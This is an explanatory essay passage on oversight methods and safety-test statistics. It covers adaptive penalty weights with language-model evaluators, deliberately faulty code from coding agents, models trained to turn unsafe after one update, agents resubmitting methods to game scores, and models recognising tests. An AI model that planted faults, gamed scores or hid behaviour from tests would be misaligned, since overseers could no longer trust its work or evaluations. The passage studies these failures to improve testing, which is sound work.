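Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same worlds the agents had trained in. They used a single auxiliary goal, the output of a small network trained to summarise what the agent sees. How much the choice of goal mattered depended on the task. When they replaced this goal with a random function of the image, AUP lost its advantage over PPO in the task with red cells, but still removed 48 percent of the side effects in the task with random growth.

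They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The starting state is a reasonable baseline only if nothing but the agent changes the cells. In two of the three tasks without random growth, this penalty led to fewer side effects than AUP but also less reward. With random growth, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

The weight had a threshold here too. Raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving. Results got worse with four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. But the summarising network had only one output in that comparison, so by their description the goals differed only in scale. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a varied set of goals would help.

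### A weight that responds to losses

AUP leaves designers to guess the weight. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust it after every action, and this gives them a guarantee. They also replace the auxiliary goals with evaluators, which can be any programs that score actions, such as small language models. The method works as follows:

1. The main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. One of them is a baseline action, such as doing nothing.
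2. Each evaluator scores every action. An action's penalty Δ is the sum of the differences between its scores and the baseline's.
3. The program takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, and chooses the baseline if there is a tie.
4. It observes the loss ℓ, between 0 and 1, and changes the weight to λ + η(ℓ − α), where α is the target loss and η a step size.

A harmful action raises the weight and a harmless one lowers it, much as misses and successes change the error rate in adaptive conformal inference. The theorem bounds the average loss over the first T actions:

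$$\text{average loss}\;\leq\;\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{T}.$$

Here λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the program choose the baseline in every state. Summing the weight updates, as in adaptive conformal inference, shows that the average loss is α plus the total change in the weight divided by ηT. Once the weight reaches λ̄, the program takes the baseline action, which does no harm, so the weight falls. The weight therefore never exceeds λ̄ + η, which gives the bound.

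The theorem assumes that the baseline action is always harmless, that the evaluators score every other action differently from it, and that the program receives each loss exactly and without delay. It also requires finitely many states and actions and a starting weight of at most λ̄ + η. Situations can arise in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. Unlike the norm in SafeOpt, λ̄ does not have to be supplied, but the guarantee takes longer to take effect when λ̄ is large.

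With α = 0.1, η = 0.1, λ₀ = 0 and λ̄ = 2, the bound is 31 percent after 100 actions and 12 percent after 1,000. In the worst case, the first 23 actions are all harmful, because each raises the weight by only 0.09. The harmful run can be longer if harmless actions come first. In the basic version, they can lower the weight below zero, which rewards the agent for departing from the baseline. After 300 harmless actions the weight would be −3, and 56 harmful actions could follow. Stopping the weight at zero, as Overman and Bayati do in their coding experiment, limits the run to 23. They acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to rare catastrophes.

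### One method, several failure shapes

Overman and Bayati also analysed failures of some of the assumptions, and the form of the degradation depends on which assumption fails.

If the observed losses contain random errors that average zero, their effect shrinks as the number of actions grows. For errors with a typical size of 0.5, the bound on the loss is 12 percentage points higher after 100 actions but only 1.2 points higher after 10,000, with 95 percent confidence. The effect of delays also shrinks, since seeing losses up to D steps late adds only D/T to the bound after T steps. But if the errors are biased, and each observed loss can be wrong by up to σ in either direction, the bound on the long-run loss rises by σ no matter how many actions are taken.

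In practice, much feedback is a yes or a no. The errors then can't average zero, because a monitor can only underrate a harmful action and only overrate a harmless one. If it misses half of all harmful actions, the measured loss is 10 percent when the true loss is 20 percent. In general, missing a share m of harmful actions raises the long-run limit from α to α/(1 − m). Overman and Bayati's bound for biased errors doesn't help here, because a missed harm is an error of 1.

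Errors by the evaluators affect the weight that the program needs. Let B be the largest advantage in utility that any action has over the baseline, k the smallest penalty that error-free evaluators would give a harmful action, and s the evaluators' largest possible total error. The errors can affect the scores of both the action and the baseline, so the penalty may be too small by 2s. A weight of

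$$\frac{B}{k-2s}$$

is then enough to rule out every harmful action. This analysis requires the evaluators to distinguish only harmful actions from the baseline, not all of them. The table uses B = 1, k = 0.5, η = 0.1 and a starting weight of zero.

| Evaluator error s | Sufficient weight | Actions until the bound is within 1 point of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2,100 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 10,100 |
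| 0.24 | 50 | 50,100 |
| 0.25 | No finite weight | Never |

The sufficient weight grows without limit as s approaches 0.25, but the long-run target stays the same until then. At 0.25, the errors can hide a harmful action completely, and no weight prevents the program from taking it. With a 10 percent target, however, the bound after 1,000 actions is 12, 20 and 60 percent for the first three rows, so to an experimenter who stopped there, results would seem to worsen steeply but continuously.

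The assumption of a harmless baseline is stronger than necessary. The weight adjustment comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), which applies it to decisions such as how much distance a robot should keep from pedestrians. The paper requires only that the cautious baseline's average loss be no more than the target over every stretch of some fixed length. With a 10 percent target, a baseline that does harm 5 percent of the time is acceptable.

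If waiting does harm 20 percent of the time, the program can get stuck. Each harmful wait raises the penalty's weight, which makes the program wait even more, although another action might have been harmless. Its long-run loss is then 20 percent. The predicted loss is therefore flat until the baseline's harm rate reaches the 10 percent target, and rises in proportion after that. An undetectable harmful action has a similar effect. If it comes up in 5 percent of situations, the program can compensate by being more cautious in the others, but if it comes up in 30 percent, nothing can bring the loss down to 10 percent.

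### Which experiments broke an assumption

Overman and Bayati compared their method with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where the agent crosses the habitat of eight species, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With the adjusted weight, the agent earned a reward of 70, and 22.9 percent of its steps were harmful. With a fixed weight of 0.2, it earned 62 at almost the same rate of harm, 22.5 percent. Under the adjusted weight, the rate of harm also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3.

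The seasons break AUP's informal assumption that one weight suits all conditions, but they don't break any assumption of the new theorem, which allows any sequence of situations. The baseline action, staying put, may well have broken one of the theorem's assumptions, though. The loss depends on whether there are animals in the cell where the agent ends up, and nothing in the published description stops animals from appearing in the cell where it waits. This might also explain why, in a 70-step summer run, the fixed-weight agent harmed more animals than the other agent (88 compared with 61) even though it waited longer. Overman and Bayati attribute this result to a badly calibrated weight. They don't report how often waiting did harm, so the size of any violation is unknown.

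In a winter run, the adjusted agent harmed 55 animals and the fixed-weight agent harmed 19. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because the adjusted agent explored almost twice as many cells. But the loss counts a step that harms one animal the same as a step that harms ten, so the guarantee doesn't limit the number of animals harmed.

They also tested the method on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of a weaker language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, evaluated them. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

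| Target | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The rates slightly above target are compatible with the theorem. In the first game with a 5 percent target, the weight peaked at 0.82 on average, which implies a bound of at least 13 percent after 100 steps. With a 15 percent target, reward in the first game was as high as with no penalty, but in the second game it was a fifth lower than with no penalty.

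These games are close to a control in which every assumption holds. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that number, so the baseline was harmless by definition. The model that counted violations also supplied the losses, so the program had the exact losses even if the model had misjudged the action. Comparing the model's counts with the benchmark's human annotations would show how many violations the model missed. One assumption did formally fail. The theorem assumes a maximum loss of 1, and an action with two extra violations has a loss of 2, but this should only slow the approach to the target.

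The largest experiment used 300 real programming tasks. A coding agent wrote three solutions for each task, and the most thorough one contained a deliberate fault about half the time. The baseline was the least thorough solution, which never contained a deliberate fault. With a 10 percent target, the program accepted faulty code in 9.7 percent of tasks and solved 15.3 percent. Always taking the baseline solved 12.0 percent of tasks. Always taking the most thorough solution solved 29.0 percent but accepted faulty code in 55.0 percent.

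Overman and Bayati varied this set-up in several ways. When the share of thorough solutions with faults jumped from 20 to 80 percent partway through, their method's rate of accepted faults was 6.1 percent against a 5 percent target, while a method based on majority votes reached 18.2 percent. In a repeat with other models and a 10 percent target, going from one evaluator to ten lowered the rate from 12.2 to 9.7 percent. The theorem already allows both changes, so the results show that the method works as proved and that majority voting adapts more slowly, but not what happens outside the assumptions.

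They came closest to testing outside the assumptions when they chose the baseline in other ways, such as by taking the solution with the highest average score. The rate stayed between 9.8 and 11.1 percent. A baseline chosen this way could be faulty, which would break the assumption that it is harmless. But they don't report how often the baseline was faulty, and if it was in fewer than 10 percent of tasks, Lekeufack and colleagues' weaker condition may still have held.

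No experiment added errors or delays to the losses. Overman and Bayati saved every score and test result, so they could replay the coding run while hiding a chosen share of the faults from the program. With a 10 percent target, hiding 10, 30 and 50 percent of the faults should raise the long-run limit to 11, 14 and 20 percent respectively. They could also mark a growing share of the baseline solutions as faulty to check whether the loss stays flat until that share reaches 10 percent.

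## Running enough trials and reporting the result

A safety test often ends without a single failure. The failure rate may still be above zero, and the number of runs determines how small a rate the experimenter can claim.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose that each run fails independently with probability p. The chance that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, an experimenter needs enough runs that a clean record would have at most a 5 percent chance if the rate were p:

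$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For p = 1 percent, the formula gives 298.07, so the experimenter needs 299 clean runs, and for 0.1 percent, 2,995. The required number is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Fifteen clean runs show only that the rate is below 18 percent, while 10,000 clean runs, as in SafeOpt's control, show that it is below 0.03 percent.

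If one run fails, the experimenter needs 473 runs in total to make the 1 percent claim, and if two fail, 628. They have to choose the number in advance. If they plan 299 runs and extend the test to 473 after seeing one failure, a method that fails exactly 1 percent of the time would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. A small test can also reject a good method. One with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure.

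The runs must be independent samples of whatever the claim is about. If an experimenter trains three agents and runs each for 100 episodes, the 300 episodes provide a lot of evidence about those three agents but little about the training method. If one in ten trained agents always fails and the rest never do, the experimenter has a 73 percent chance of seeing no failures. To support a claim about the training method, the experimenter needs to train 299 agents.

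Careless use of random numbers can also make runs dependent. Programs generate these numbers from a starting value called a seed. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2017) show how one way of choosing seeds makes each simulated dataset of four values share three with the previous one. They advise setting the seed once and storing the generator's state before every run, so that anyone can replay a failed run.

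Crashed runs make the failure rate uncertain. If 21 of 320 runs crash and the other 299 are clean, the rate could be anything from zero to almost 7 percent. Morris and colleagues recommend looking at missing results before any other measure, because results are seldom missing at random. In a safety test, it is prudent to count a crash as a failure until someone has explained it.

When failures are common, the number of runs determines how precisely their rate can be measured. A measured rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of runs, so measuring a rate of 10 percent with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 900 runs. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from one volume of a statistics journal and found that 93 did not mention the uncertainty from using a limited number of runs.

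Using the same seeds at every violation size makes differences easier to see, because chance then affects results at neighbouring sizes in a similar way. Suppose the failure rate is 10 percent at one violation size and 12 percent at the next, with 1,000 runs at each. With separate seeds, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points. With shared seeds, it is 0.4 points if every run that fails at the smaller violation also fails at the larger one.

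### Telling a cliff from a slope

An invented experiment can show how to locate a sudden change. Engineers tune a robot arm with LoSBO, the safe exploration method that relies on a limit on how steeply performance can change between settings. Settings with a performance of at least 0 are safe, the best possible performance is 2, and the arm breaks if performance falls below −0.2. The engineers supply a slope limit of 4, but the true slope can exceed it by a percentage v. As derived earlier, the shortfall below the threshold is at most v times the safety margin. Because the margin is at most 2, the shortfall is at most 2v, so no arm can break unless v exceeds 10 percent.

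The experimenter starts with a coarse grid of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. With the most dangerous performance function they have found, no runs break an arm at 10 percent, but 98 percent of runs do at 20 percent. They then test the midpoint, 15 percent, and keep halving whichever interval contains the rise. After testing 12.5 and 11.25 percent, they know that the breakage rate rises from 0 to 96 percent between 10 and 11.25 percent.

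No finite number of runs can prove that a curve jumps, since a smooth curve can be arbitrarily steep. The runs can only show how narrow the interval is over which the curve rises. The experimenter can stop refining that interval once it is narrower than the uncertainty in v during actual use. If engineers can estimate the slope only to within 5 percent, a rise over 1.25 points is effectively a jump. The shortfall grows steadily over the same range, so whether the result looks like a jump also depends on the choice of measure.

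When the data are noisy, the experimenter can fit two competing curves, one that rises smoothly and one that stays flat up to a change point and then jumps to a new level. The fairest way to compare them is to test their predictions at a violation size v that neither was fitted to. Suppose 10 percent of runs fail at v = 20 percent and 50 percent fail at v = 40 percent. At v = 30 percent, a straight line predicts that 30 percent of runs will fail, while a single jump predicts either 10 or 50 percent. If 30 of 100 new runs fail there, the result is at least four standard errors from both of the jump's predictions.

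A change-point fit has an unfair advantage over a smooth curve because the program can put the jump wherever chance produced one in the data. To correct for this, the experimenter can simulate many datasets from the fitted smooth curve, fit both curves to each, and count how often the change-point fit is better by at least as much as it was on the real data. If this happens often, the real data are not evidence of a cliff.

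An average can hide a split between two kinds of outcome. Morris and colleagues describe a statistical procedure that was right on average, even though its estimates fell into two clusters on either side of the true value and almost none were near it. The quantilising agent's average reward has the same problem, because each run should end on either a good tile or the corrupt one. Plotting every run would show the split.

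In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues examined how researchers report results in deep reinforcement learning, where training takes so much computation that they often make only a few runs. They recommended giving intervals instead of single numbers and plotting, for each score, the share of runs that exceed it. Both practices suit safety tests. They also recommended the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs and is less sensitive to outliers, but it would be a mistake to use it as the headline figure of a safety test. If 20 percent of runs end in disaster and the rest score 1, the interquartile mean is 1, as it would be if every run had scored 1.

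### Searching for the worst case

To find a worst-case violation, testers usually generate many candidates, try each a few times and keep the most harmful. The measured harm of that candidate is then too high, because this method favours candidates that happened to fail more often than their true rate. Suppose there are 500 candidates, each with a true failure rate of 5 percent, and the testers run each 20 times. There is a 72 percent chance that at least one fails five or more times, giving it a measured failure rate of at least 25 percent. The testers would then report it as a dangerous worst case, even though it is no more harmful than the others.

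The remedy is to find the violation on one set of seeds and measure its rate on another. If the selected candidate's true failure rate is 5 percent, 299 new runs should produce about 15 failures. If the search also tunes the candidate over many rounds, the testers should not use the measurement seeds until the tuning is over.

The same bias affects searches for good results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods that reduce faults such as deception. They note that the best score for each fault is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. For two further tests, they chose among the leading methods by their scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, then measured the chosen method with an audit that had played no part in the choice. Some agents resubmitted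 an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, which the researchers counted as cheating.

A search that finds no harmful candidates is harder to interpret than one that finds some. If testers draw 2,995 candidates at random and none is harmful, they can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.1 percent of candidates drawn this way are harmful. But an adversary or a strong optimiser needs only one harmful candidate, and may search among those that random sampling rarely draws.

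Under the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. Testers can measure how likely a search is to expose flaws by planting some. Suppose they make 20 copies of the robot arm's program, disable the safety check in a different small range of settings in each, and run the search on all of them. A clean result on the real program is good evidence against flaws of that kind if the search found 18 of the 20 planted flaws, but weak evidence if it found only three. In either case, it is little evidence against flaws that nobody thought to plant.

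Shah and colleagues suggest that the people who attack a system should not be the ones who built its defences, since a single team may have the same blind spots in both roles. They also suggest loosening the defences' thresholds to make the system easier to attack. In an out-of-assumption test, the testers should report any such advantage given to the attackers, along with the number of candidates, the runs per candidate and the computing time, so that readers can judge how much effort went into the search.

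### Results that expire when the model changes

Developers often update a model after testing it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that testing only a fixed model's answers, even with unlimited questions, cannot guarantee that the model will still behave after one more training step. The proof relies on the fact that models with different weights can give identical answers.

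A model with two weights can show the effect. Its output is the input multiplied by both weights, and a training step lowers each weight by 0.01 times the other. In the first version, both weights are 1. In the second, they are 10 and 0.1. Both versions return their input unchanged, so no one can tell them apart from their outputs alone. After the training step, the first version's weights are both 0.99, and it multiplies its input by about 0.98. The second version's weights are 9.999 and 0, so it always returns zero. Bakman and colleagues do the same with the layers of a large network, choosing the weights so that one step on harmless data produces a forbidden answer.

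They also trained two small language models to behave well until their next update. One of these, based on Llama 3.2, gave safe responses to 95 percent of a set of harmful requests. After one training step on 32 ordinary instructions, this fell to 9 percent. The unmodified Llama model stayed at 97 percent after the same step. But the effect depended on the update. A step on mathematics problems left the altered model at 92 percent.

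Bakman and colleagues built these models on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training produces them. The theorem also doesn't cover a tester who can change the weights. Such a tester can apply the planned update to a copy and test that, but the result holds only for that update. An experimenter can also treat updating as a violation, measure its size in training steps, and plot how performance declines as the steps increase. In either case, a test result applies to one version of a model, and the report should name that version.

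### What to report

Morris and colleagues design simulation studies under five headings (ADEMP): aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands (the quantities to be estimated), methods and performance measures. They note that unrealistically extreme data can be useful in studies that aim "to stretch or break methods". In an out-of-assumption test, the data-generating mechanism violates an assumption of the theorem, and the estimand is the quantity that the theorem bounds.

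This kind of test also needs entries that an ordinary simulation study doesn't, including the theorem, the in-assumption control and the effort spent on the search. The control corresponds to their advice to include methods with known properties to check the code. They cite a case where correcting one line of code completely changed a study's results.

The table fills in a report for the invented robot-arm experiment.

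| Entry | Robot-arm experiment |
|---|---|
| Theorem | LoSBO never tries a setting with a performance below 0 |
| Assumptions | The starting setting is safe, measurement errors are at most 0.1, and the slope is at most 4 |
| Assumption broken | The slope limit, which the true slope exceeds by 0 to 40 percent |
| Measures, fixed in advance | Deepest shortfall in each run, and share of runs that break an arm. A rise of over 50 points in that share within 5 points of v counts as abrupt |
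| In-assumption control | At v = 0, no setting below 0 in 299 runs on random functions or 299 on the worst function |
| Predicted curve | Shortfall of at most 2v, and no broken arms up to v = 10 percent |
| Worst case found | A function with its steepest drop right beside its peak |
| Search effort | 500 candidate functions at each violation size, 20 runs each. The winner was run again with 299 new seeds. The search found 18 of 20 planted flaws |
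| Negative results | A second search, which varied the pattern of measurement errors, found nothing worse |
| Code | Program, seeds and the result of every run, all public |

A separate table shows the measured curve. The brackets give 90 percent intervals, so each endpoint is a one-sided 95 percent limit.

| Slope above the limit by | Predicted greatest shortfall | Typical shortfall, worst function | Arms broken, random functions | Arms broken, worst function |
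|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% (0–1.0) | 0% (0–1.0) |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0% (0–1.0) | 0% (0–1.0) |
| 11.25% | 0.225 | 0.22 | Not run | 96.0% (93.6–97.7) |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.7% (0.1–2.1) | 98.0% (96.1–99.1) |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 2.3% (1.1–4.4) | 98.3% (96.5–99.3) |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 5.0% (3.1–7.6) | 98.7% (97.0–99.5) |

The decline is gradual with random functions, because the search usually misses the steepest slope, but it is abrupt, by the definition fixed in advance, with the worst function. Reporting only one of the last two columns would mislead a reader who needed the other. The theorem rules out any unsafe setting in the control, so even one would have pointed to a fault in the program.

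The experimenter should write down the predicted curve, like the measures, before the first run. The agents in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner had to describe each method before training, and the system then froze the description. Plans sometimes change for good reasons. *Tidy simulation* (2025), which also uses the ADEMP headings, gives the example of a model that turns out to be incompatible with one kind of simulated data. The report should list each such change with its date.

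Breaking two assumptions together multiplies the number of runs. Six sizes for each of two violations make 36 combinations, or 10,764 runs at 299 each. Morris and colleagues describe an approach that needs fewer runs. The experimenter varies each violation alone, uses the results to predict what happens when both are at their largest, and then tests that one combination. This takes 12 combinations in total, or 3,588 runs. If the prediction is wrong, the two violations interact, and the experimenter has to test more combinations.

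### From a test result to a safety case

Shah and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A degradation curve can support one step of such an argument by showing how much harm to expect from a violation of a given size. Another step has to show how large the violation will be in use, which requires evidence from the real system.

For the robot arm, the engineers could measure the steepest slope on 299 arms of the same make, using test stands where a bad setting does no damage. If none exceeds the limit by more than 10 percent, they can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of arms do. The proof rules out breakage in arms within that 10 percent margin, so the overall risk is below 1 percent even if every other arm breaks.

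The engineers could use the test result to argue for a much lower figure. At v = 20 percent, the upper limit for random functions is 2.1 percent, and 2.1 percent of 1 percent is about 0.02 percent. But this also assumes that no arm exceeds the limit by more than 20 percent and that real arms resemble the random functions. A reviewer of the safety case should ask for evidence of both. If an optimiser or an adversary could steer the arm towards functions like the worst one, the engineers should keep to the 1 percent figure.

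Combining several results is harder, because they may share a mistake, just as several safety methods may share an assumption. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will underestimate the risk, even if no paper is wrong given its stated uncertainty. Tests outside a proof's assumptions would have a similar weakness if they all ran in the same simulator.

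Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned about research done by AI agents, which could soon include tests like these. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect errors in automated alignment research to be harder to find than errors in human work, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. An experiment's code is relatively easy to check, but it is harder to check whether a simulated violation resembles a real one, so people should review that judgement most closely. To measure how much a review can be trusted, they also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another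 team tries to find them.

Whether a test would have detected a problem is already a practical question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, including that its Claude models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Such a review can reveal gaps in the reasoning, but it isn't a severe test in Mayo's sense, because it can't measure how often the company's methods would miss a problem.

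Anthropic's argument didn't rest on a theorem, so nobody could have tested it outside a proof's assumptions in the strict sense. Planting known problems would still show what the methods can detect. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees a wider obstacle: AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. A stated bound, the size of the assumption violation and a predicted curve would give outsiders something to check.

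Once the system is in use, operators should monitor the violation as well as the harm, because harm may appear only after the system has passed a cliff. For the robot arm, they can do this with the arm's own measurements. If two settings 0.25 apart differ in measured performance by 1.3, and each measurement may be off by up to 0.1, the true slope between them is at least (1.3 − 0.2)/0.25 = 4.4. This is 10 percent above the limit, so the operators should stop the search at once. The check can't detect a steep slope in a region the arm hasn't tried yet.

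If operators can't measure a violation directly, such as a supervisor's undetected mistakes, they can have a second person recheck a random sample of decisions. They should also decide in advance which reading will trigger which response. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A numerical threshold with a prescribed measurement method leaves less room for such disagreements. The rule could be to halt the arm whenever the calculated slope exceeds 4, and to repeat the tests before restarting if anyone has changed the program.
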